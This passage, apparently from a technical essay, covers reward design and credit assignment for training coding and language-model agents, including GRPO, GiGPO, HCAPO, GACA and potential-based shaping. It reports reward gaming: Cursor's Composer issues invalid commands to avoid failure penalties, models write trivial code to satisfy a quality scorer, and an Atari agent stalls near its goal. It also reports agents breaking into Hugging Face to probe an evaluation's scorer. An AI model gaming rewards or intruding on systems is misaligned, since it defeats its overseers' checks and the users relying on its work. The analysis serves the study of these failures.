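The most direct evidence comes from *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), which compares training with and without a reward for code quality, using the policy-gradient method GRPO. The model trained with the reward wrote code that scored higher on the quality measure and that human annotators also judged to be better. Its code was also shorter and at least as likely to pass the tests. Training without the quality reward therefore missed an available improvement, though the comparison doesn't show that it made the code worse than before training.

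*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, identifies two features of current training that could plausibly make code verbose. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to give long answers higher scores, and the GRPO training algorithm has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Nobody had directly tested whether either one affects code quality. Kadam also compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, so if training on tests does harm quality, other improvements have so far outweighed the harm.

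### Grading quality as well as correctness

One remedy is to add a quality grade to the reward. *SWE-TRACE*, for example, uses a rubric to judge whether the agent is changing the right files and how good its patch is. The grade arrives as quickly as the test result and can distinguish between two patches that both pass, but it is still only a proxy for how well the code will last. Kadam reports that models trained on a single automated quality score learnt to write trivial code, which has few faults to find. Requiring patches to pass the tests before they are graded would prevent this.

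Subtler gaming would remain. In Kadam's experiments, methods that used feedback from an automatic code checker reduced the number of issues that checker counted, but on other measures they didn't reliably beat the simpler method of generating several programs and picking the best. When the model repeatedly revised its code to satisfy the checker, a separate AI judge rated the result lower.

### Rewarding the next change too

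Training could instead use longer episodes, in which the agent must carry out several change requests on its own code and earns a reward for each. If each change counts as one step and γ is 0.9, the developer's xrange patch leads to a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while the agent's patch leads to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 because the third change fails. Training on the first test result alone would score the two patches equally.

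Old repositories contain sequences of real requests, so training doesn't have to wait months for new ones. Someone other than the agent should write the tests, because the agent could write easy ones. Longer episodes need more samples, and their final reward still covers only the changes the designer included. An agent might learn to prepare for the kinds of requests that are common in training and neglect others.

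### Learning from users' edits

Training on live use supplies real requests, so designers don't have to invent them. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the code it suggests as they type. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. A user can notice an obvious mistake in that time, but the developer learns almost nothing about how easy the code will be to maintain.

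Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it again. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit stays is a later signal than whether the user accepts it, but the post doesn't specify how long edits were tracked. Messy code may also stay for years if it works.

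Composer also learnt to game the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learnt to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Later, it learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, so asking is the better choice. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

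Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and will object. The argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and programmers can't yet object to problems with an edit that they will only discover months later.

Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours, so users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Those judgments would be a better signal, but they would still arrive the same day. If the company waited six months to see how an edit had held up, a model updated every five hours would have changed more than 800 times by then.

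## One reward at the end of many steps: language-model agents

When users judge several hours of an agent's work as a whole, the training method must determine which of its hundreds of actions led to that judgment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem and reports that agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn, counted here as one step, is one response from the model followed by the result of its action. In one coding setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The reward for a whole attempt is usually a single number, 1 for success or 0 for failure, so a wrong command on turn 3 can cause dozens of sound actions after it to receive the same penalty.

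### From one score to an update

The update rule for a single answer extends to an episode of T steps. Let τ stand for the whole sequence of situations and actions, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) for the final reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where the sum covers every possible episode. Changing the parameters θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient of J is Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ). Since ∇P = P ∇ log P, this equals the average of R(τ) ∇ log P(τ) over episodes that the policy itself produces. A developer can therefore estimate it by running the agent.

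P(τ) is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. This leaves

∇J = E[(R − b) × (∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T|s_T))].

Subtracting a constant b, such as the average reward, doesn't change the expected value, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. The expression inside the outer brackets, computed from one episode, is called the REINFORCE estimator. It multiplies each action's ∇ log π by the same R − b, whether or not that action affected the result.

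### Why longer episodes need more samples

Suppose an agent chooses A or B at every step, each with probability ½, and a single parameter controls its tendency to choose A at all of them. At one step, choosing A gives a final reward R of 1 and choosing B gives 0. The other n steps don't affect the reward. If the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of the parameter, ∇ log π is +½ for each A and −½ for each B. With a baseline b of ½, R − b is +½ if the agent chose A at the step that matters and −½ if it chose B.

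At the decisive step the two factors always have the same sign, so that step contributes exactly ¼, which is the true gradient. Every other step contributes +¼ or −¼ at random. These contributions average to zero, but each adds 1/16 to the variance:

mean of the estimate = 1/4, variance of the estimate = n/16.

With 100 irrelevant steps, the standard deviation is 2.5, ten times the true gradient, and an update from one episode points the wrong way about 46% of the time. Averaging 100 episodes reduces the standard deviation to the size of the gradient. With 1,000 irrelevant steps, the same accuracy takes 1,000 episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to their length.

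That exact proportion assumes that an episode has one decisive step regardless of its length, that the agent succeeds half the time, and that its irrelevant choices are independent of one another. If longer tasks contain more decisive steps, the gradient grows too, and the number of samples needed rises more slowly. A real network also has many parameters, so some of the noise falls on parameters that have little to do with the decisive step. But if the actions in an episode tend to vary together, their noise adds up instead of partly cancelling. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) derives an upper bound on the variance, and this bound grows with the square of the episode's length.

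The problem also appears when an agent makes more decisions in the same amount of time. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) shows that, in environments with some randomness, the variance of the policy gradient estimate grows without limit as the time between decisions shrinks.

A common refinement of REINFORCE credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't affect the past. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of REINFORCE grows as a power of episode length, while the variance of the refined version doesn't depend on episode length. When the only reward comes at the end, every action precedes it, so the two estimators are identical and the refinement doesn't help.

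### Success becomes rare

The toy agent succeeded half the time however long the task was, but in most real tasks each extra step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task in about one attempt in 23,000. With a probability of 0.999 per step, it would complete the 1,000-step task in about 37% of attempts.

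Real agents can often notice and undo a mistake, which makes them more successful than this calculation implies. They can also do worse, because one mistake may make the next more likely. An agent that never succeeds receives a reward of 0 every time. The average is then also 0, so R − b is 0, and averaging over more attempts still produces no update.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at one task

Most of the recent work on language-model agents builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage,

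A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The group average replaces a learned value function, which for a language model would usually require training a second network of similar size.

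Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but if four succeed, each gets 1.00. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that very easy and very hard tasks can therefore have too much influence on training, and also considers a version without the division.

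When every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. An agent with a 37% success rate rarely has this problem, since about 97% of its groups of eight include both a success and a failure. For the agent that succeeds once in 23,000 attempts, only about one group in 2,900 contains a success. The other groups use as much compute but don't change the policy. A group in which every attempt succeeds also produces no update, but in that case the agent has nothing more to learn from the reward.

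One remedy is to start the agent close to the goal. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a successful run of each training task, place the agent near its end and train until the agent reliably finishes. They then move the starting point back a few steps and repeat. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent that starts 100 steps before the end of a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time, so GRPO has many successes and failures to compare.

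As the starting point moves back, the final reward has to cover more steps again. Du and colleagues therefore split each attempt in two. They judge the opening steps by how often the agent succeeds when it continues from where those steps end, and the closing steps by comparing several continuations from that same point. The method needs an initial successful run and an environment that can restart in the middle of a task. Both are usually available in a simulator but may be missing on a live website.

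### Comparing attempts at the same state

GRPO compares whole attempts, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt. A developer could try eight alternatives at each step of a 50-step attempt and see how each turned out, but that would take 400 continuations averaging about 25 steps, or about 10,000 extra steps. Feng and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding. Their method, GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), instead identifies states that the existing attempts have in common.

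In an example used to explain GiGPO, an agent is shopping online. On one attempt, it opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. On another attempt, it reaches the same results page, clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. The agent has now been on that results page three times and taken a different action each time, so GiGPO compares the outcomes that followed those actions.

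GiGPO scores each action by its discounted return. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the successful attempt ends one step after the agent opens the first item and three steps after it opens the second. The returns are 0.95 for the first item, 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for the second and 0 for the next page, with an average of 0.60. Before any division by the standard deviation, the step-level advantages are therefore +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. GiGPO adds these to the advantage of the whole attempt.

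The ranking is sensible, but the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered. It ranks below the right item only because discounting penalises the detour, and with γ = 1 the two would tie. GiGPO also needs states to recur. They often do when an agent moves around a small simulated house, but probably much less often in a long coding session, where almost every edit creates a new state. Even when two attempts reach the same page, the agent may have learnt different things on the way.

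### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the idea in a method called HCAPO. After a successful attempt, they show the model the final state and compute the probability it would now give to each action it took. In theory, the credit for an action is

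credit = (probability given the result / original probability) × discounted final reward.

If an agent was looking for a mug and found it in the third drawer, knowing this might raise the probability of opening that drawer from 0.1 to 0.6, which multiplies that action's credit by six. The probability of an unnecessary stop at the sink might fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which halves its credit. The probability of walking into the kitchen might stay at 0.9, which leaves its credit unchanged.

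In practice, HCAPO divides each hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability in the attempt instead of by the original probability. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that this departs from the theory. In the mug example, the average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.6, so the multipliers become 1.0 for the drawer, 0.5 for the sink and 1.5 for the kitchen. The obvious action now gets more credit than the one that found the mug. The paper's own method, also called RELACE, scores each action both with and without knowledge of the result.

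Neither method can use hindsight to find the mistake in a failed attempt. Both multiply their weights by the final reward, so when that reward is 0, every step gets a weighted return of 0. A failed attempt can still serve as a comparison for successful ones, but if every attempt in the group fails, hindsight adds no information.

HCAPO adds little computation, because the model only scores text it has already written. Tan and colleagues report that the extra work takes 8.3% of training time.

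### Mixing two kinds of credit

Whole-attempt credit reflects the true result but hardly distinguishes between steps, while step-level credit is more specific but often rests on only a few comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GACA, that changes the balance from step to step:

advantage = (1 − λ) × whole-attempt advantage + λ × step-level advantage.

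The weight λ depends on how improbable the model's response was, measured per token and relative to the average for that attempt. A response of average improbability gets a λ of 0.75. One at least twice as improbable gets a λ of 1, so its credit comes entirely from the step-level comparison. The reasoning is that an improbable response often marks a point where the agent could easily have done something else, so it helps to compare the alternatives.

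A separate check supports part of this reasoning. At pairs of steps from 32 attempts, the researchers sampled new responses and measured how often two of them led to different actions. The rate was 18% at the steps with the more improbable original responses and 10% at the others. This shows that the agent's actions varied more at those steps, but not that the choice of action mattered more.

### Results on two short tasks

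Researchers have tested all these methods on the same two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of a house and does chores such as finding an object and heating it. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. PPO here uses a learned value function.

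| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

Step-level credit seems to help. GiGPO beats GRPO by 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 8 on WebShop. HCAPO and GiGPO are too close to rank on ALFWorld because they differ by less than a point, while HCAPO's results vary by 2 to 4 points between training runs. Training with a learned value function did much worse than GRPO in the smaller model but slightly better in the larger one, so dropping the value function isn't always an improvement.

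The gaps between papers are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods, and the GACA paper did the same for its main comparison. The two papers also give different WebShop figures for GiGPO, which the GACA paper lists as 67.4 and 75.2.

GACA's control runs show how much this can matter. A 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld with only whole-attempt credit, which makes the method very similar to GRPO, completed 85.9% of tasks, compared with the 72.8% quoted for GRPO. The difference could come from more training, different settings or the choice of checkpoint, but not from better credit assignment. It is therefore fairer to measure GACA's benefit against this control, which gives a gain of about 11 points instead of 24.

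| Credit used, ALFWorld, 1.5B model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Whole-attempt only | 85.9% |
| GACA, with its weights shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Simply mixing the two kinds of credit accounts for most of those 11 points. Varying the mixture adds 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The large drop after shuffling suggests that the weights carry information about individual steps. But the researchers trained only one GACA model of each size, and for this one they evaluated a checkpoint every five updates and reported the best. The published margin of error covers repeated tests of that checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

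These tasks are also short. ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps, and WebShop allows 15 in most of these tests. On WebShop, agents trained with GRPO took about 7.8 steps on average, and those trained with HCAPO took about 5.8. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 15-step task 86% of the time, so nearly every group would contain a success. The results provide little evidence about tasks of 1,000 steps, where the same agent would almost never succeed.

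### Longer searches and uncertain credit

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on the harder task of answering questions by searching through many documents. When the transcript becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied the important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, training gives the cited turns more credit.

An agent could learn to cite every turn, so the method checks citations against other attempts at the same question. A search gets extra credit if several successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do. It gets no extra credit if both kinds cite it, and a larger penalty if only failed attempts repeatedly cite it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of such questions, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test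 has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions, respectively.

Matching states, hindsight probabilities and citations all estimate credit from records of what happened. Zhang proves that such records may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent resends an order whenever a shop's server is busy and never when it is idle. The log doesn't show the state of the server, and every attempt succeeds. Resending may have saved orders that would otherwise have been lost. But the log would be identical if those orders would have gone through anyway and resending while the server was idle would have created a costly duplicate.

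To find out what an action caused, researchers have to restore the exact state before it, run both alternatives and compare the results. Restoring the text of a conversation isn't enough if the server has changed in the meantime. Without such a test, Zhang argues, researchers should treat a credit score as a prediction or a proxy, not as a measure of the action's effect.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that researchers respond to uninformative final scores in the same way in training and testing, by creating signals for individual steps. Chen and colleagues warn that both sets of signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent trained on a mistaken idea of progress could then score well on a test that shares the mistake.

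### Why theory is more optimistic

Some mathematical results seem to contradict the claim that longer tasks need many more episodes. They concern how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected return is close to the best possible. Earlier results usually allowed a reward of up to 1 at each step, so longer episodes had larger possible returns. As *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) explains, Jiang and Agarwal proposed in 2018 limiting the total reward for an episode to 1, a condition that a single reward for success meets.

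Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must still grow as a power of the horizon. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this by showing that the number need grow only logarithmically. Under exactly logarithmic growth, increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 1,000 would triple the number of episodes, whereas proportional growth would multiply it by 100.

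The proof applies to tabular problems, in which a learner can keep a separate record for every combination of situation and action. With 10 situations and 5 possible actions in each, there are 50 combinations. A 1,000-step episode provides an average of 20 observations per combination, while a 10-step episode provides only 0.2. The learner can use these observations to estimate where each action leads, then calculate a long plan without having seen the whole plan succeed. A longer episode requires a longer plan, but it also provides more data. The total number of steps still grows at least in proportion to the horizon, because each episode is longer.

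Language-model training lacks most of what makes this possible. The agent's situation is the entire transcript so far, which is rarely the same in two attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token actions. Important facts, such as the state of a server, may be hidden from the agent. The rules must also stay the same from step to step, or each step would add a new table to learn. And the policy-gradient methods described here make an attempt's actions more probable after it succeeds, without estimating where actions lead or calculating a plan.

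The theorem and the toy calculation are compatible because they describe different learners. The theorem describes what a well-designed learner can achieve when it can tabulate the whole problem, while the calculation describes one estimator that discards almost everything except the final score. Together they suggest that much of the difficulty of long episodes comes from the training method rather than from length itself. GiGPO gains a little of the tabular learner's advantage because it detects when two attempts have reached the same state.

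### When a shorter horizon learns more

If data are scarce, a developer may do better by ignoring later rewards, even when they matter. Suppose action A yields 0.3 more reward than B immediately but 0.1 less later, so A is better by 0.2 overall. Each of 100 steps also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return. The developer tries each action in 50 episodes and picks the one with the higher average.

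If the developer counts only the immediate reward, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2, and the developer correctly picks A about 93% of the time. Counting all 100 steps raises the standard error to 2.0, and the developer picks A only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With 50,000 episodes per action, the developer would pick A more than 99.9% of the time using the full return, so the short horizon would no longer have an advantage.

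The short horizon works here only because the option with the higher immediate reward is also better overall. If A reduced later reward by 0.5 instead of 0.1, B would be better overall. A developer who counted only the immediate reward would still favour A, and more data would make them more confident in the wrong choice.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a task in which a short horizon loses nothing. The agent labels handwritten digits and receives an immediate reward for each correct label. The digits are unrelated, so crediting earlier labels with later rewards only adds noise. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 step (γ = 0) to 256 steps (γ ≈ 0.992).

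They measured how the best network size grows with the computing budget. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed this relationship by a constant factor and left the growth rate about the same, although too little training made some rates hard to measure. They suspect long horizons also explain why, in the video games they studied, the best network for a given budget was smaller than in text or image generation. A smaller network leaves more of the budget for gathering experience.

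Shortening the training horizon doesn't work when an agent is rewarded only at the end. If training ignores rewards more than ten steps away, only about the last ten actions of a 100-step attempt receive any signal. A shorter horizon therefore requires some reward earlier in the attempt.

### What better credit can't change

In the toy problem with 100 irrelevant steps, a developer who knew the decisive step could learn from one episode what would otherwise take hundreds. Credit assignment reaches the same objective with fewer samples, but it can't make the outcome arrive sooner. If the reward depends on how a codebase holds up over six months, there is no reward to divide among the steps until those six months have passed.

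Better credit assignment can't improve the reward itself. When Cursor's Composer learnt to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, the invalid command was the decisive step, so a method that identified it precisely would have reinforced this behaviour sooner.

Some credit methods also change the objective slightly. For example, discounting favours quick successes, which may partly explain why WebShop runs were shorter under HCAPO. Shorter runs are an improvement if the agent drops aimless steps, but it could also save steps by no longer checking its work. Separate rewards for intermediate steps can change the objective much more.

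In August 2026, OpenAI and METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. One incident can't show whether long runs made this behaviour more likely, because that would require comparing them with shorter runs under the same reward.

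## Rewarding intermediate steps without changing the goal

The usual remedy for a late reward is to also reward progress toward the goal, which researchers call reward shaping. A robot footballer that earns reward only for goals may play for a long time before it scores by chance, so its designer might add a bonus for getting the ball. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use this example as a warning, because the bonuses can add up to more than a goal is worth. A robot that keeps touching the ball then earns more reward than one that shoots.

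In soccer, having the ball is valuable because it can lead to a goal, but it isn't what the designer wants. It should therefore earn zero reward, even though its value, meaning the return still to come, is high. A designer who adds a bonus for every touch is treating value as reward.

### A three-state example

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) model this problem with three states. An agent earns 0 per step in the common state. It earns −1 at the instrumental goal, which is useful only for what it leads to, and a large reward M at the terminal goal, which is what the designer wants.

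At each step, the agent can move or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state, where it must again wait for a move to succeed.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state and then one step in each of the other two. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. In general, this average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there.

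Now suppose the designer encourages progress by setting the reward at the instrumental goal to 5, a twentieth of M.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

Training on the proxy now favours the worst policy. A smaller bonus wouldn't help much, because staying earns more whenever the reward for the instrumental goal exceeds 0.99. The agent can collect that reward at every step, but M only once in about 102 steps.

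### How little confusion is enough

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as mixing value into the reward. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*,

where r is the true reward and V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't affect which policy scores highest. β lies above 0 and goes up to 1, where the proxy is pure value.

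In the example, an agent at the instrumental goal will earn 99 over the next two steps, compared with an average of 1.94 for any two steps. That state is therefore worth about 97 more than the common state. If the common state's value is set to zero and β = 0.05, the instrumental goal's proxy reward is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9. The terminal goal's proxy reward barely changes, and the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal.

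Theorem 1 generalises this. Choose any minimum degree of conflation β\* above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward earns the lowest possible true average:

if β ≥ β\* and π̂ maximises average r̂, then the average r under π̂ is −1.

The proof uses M > 9/β\*² and ε < β\*/3, so for β\* = 0.1, M must be above 900 and ε below 0.033. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since a β just over 0.02 is enough in the example with M = 100.

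A small error causes a large loss because it applies to a state that the agent can occupy all the time. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to such errors when the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit some state that has high value and a reward well below average.

### How learned rewards confuse the two

Reward learning can end up rewarding intermediate steps without anyone adding a bonus by hand. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Standard reward learning attributes that preference to rewards earned within the clip.

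Marklund and colleagues prove that, with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The proof assumes that people know each state's true value under the best policy, so the problem arises even without human error.

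A good real example is a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It received the learned reward for being close to success, and completing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually lengthens the time. If training rewards the short abstentions and cured patients stop coming, the AI can get more reward by never moving patients past that stage. A company would probably notice and correct this fault, but the next version might stop at another intermediate step.

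The therapist is hypothetical, and Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for most real settings. The ladder shows that the mechanism can occur in practice, but there is little evidence of how common it is.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the trap. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which rates how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

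F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus when it reaches a more promising state and loses that bonus when it leaves for a worse one. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy with this bonus is also the best policy without it. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the result with a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. One scheme adds a plain bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. The other uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step closer. The table shows what happens when the bicycle goes back and forth between two neighbouring states.

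| | True reward | With the plain bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| 1,000 loops | −2,000 | +1,000 | −2,000 |

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, where it could earn any amount of reward without reaching the goal.

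The factor γ in the formula makes the bonuses cancel under discounting too. If the two states have potentials of 0 and 3 and γ is 0.9, the forward bonus is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and the backward bonus is 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. The backward bonus comes one step later, so it counts as −2.7. Over an episode of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

total bonus = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

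If the final potential is zero, the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The same approach fixes the three-state example if the designer uses V\* as the potential. The agent gets a bonus of 97 for reaching the instrumental goal but no further bonus for staying there, so staying earns −1 per step, as it should. Moving on to the terminal goal brings a bonus of about 2, and returning from there to the common state brings a penalty of 99. With these changes, the right move earns an average of 0.97 in every state, while staying earns 0 or −1, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly.

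Klassen notes that a good potential should therefore approximate the value function. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They roughly estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

### Conditions on the guarantee

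In episodes that end, every final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Otherwise, an agent could stop just short of the goal, in a state with a potential of 9, and keep the 9. With a final potential of zero, the agent loses the 9 if it stops there.

The bonus and the true return must also use the same discount factor γ, and the agent must lose the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arrival. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't apply directly if the developer trains the potential alongside the policy. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the potential can change, but only if each departure subtracts the potential the state had when the agent arrived. If an agent received 3 on arrival and lost 2 on leaving, it would gain 1 from every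 visit.

Giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which course of action scores highest. For example, an agent might take a wasteful detour to reach the milestone.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A poor potential can slow learning by steering exploration in the wrong direction, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). In GRPO's basic form, a potential-based bonus has no effect if the developer just adds it to each attempt's total. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so the bonus shifts all the totals equally, and subtracting the group average removes the shift.

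Methods that score steps separately can benefit but may lose the exact guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a potential difference between two points in an attempt. Because this signal is applied within GRPO's normalisation, the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the signal's form, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

### Learning the potential from outcomes

Designers rarely know the value of each state in advance. Temporal-difference learning estimates it from experience by comparing successive predictions. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it changes the estimate for s by

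V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the reward plus a potential-based bonus with V as the potential.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug. The value function gives it a 50% chance of success before it finds the faulty function and 80% afterwards. Finding the function earns no reward, the discount factor γ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the first estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Training can also use this error to reinforce the search immediately.

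The patch then fails its final tests. The reward is 0 and there are no further steps, so the error for the second estimate is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80, and that estimate falls to 0.72. On the next attempt, the first estimate moves towards 0.72 instead of 0.80. If patches kept failing from this position, both estimates would approach zero. The value function is an early indicator, but like Spotify's forecasts, it can still be corrected.

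Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. The designer's potential is therefore a first guess at those values, which the learner revises as rewards arrive.

### When the outcome never arrives

Suppose what matters is whether the bug stays fixed for six months, but every training episode stops when the agent finds the faulty function. Nothing then corrects the estimate of 0.80. The earlier estimate keeps moving towards it, from 0.53 to 0.56 and eventually to 0.77 after 22 updates, and the errors shrink almost to nothing. Training would appear to the developer to have converged, even if the true chance of success were 30%.

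Potential-based bonuses can't fill this gap. If they are the only reward and the final potential is zero, every policy receives the same total, so training can't favor one over another. If the developer instead left the final potential at 0.80 to give the agent a goal, that goal would be the prediction, with the same weaknesses as a surrogate index used as a reward. The same problem arises if the final potential comes from an overseer's approval.

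### Step scores for language models

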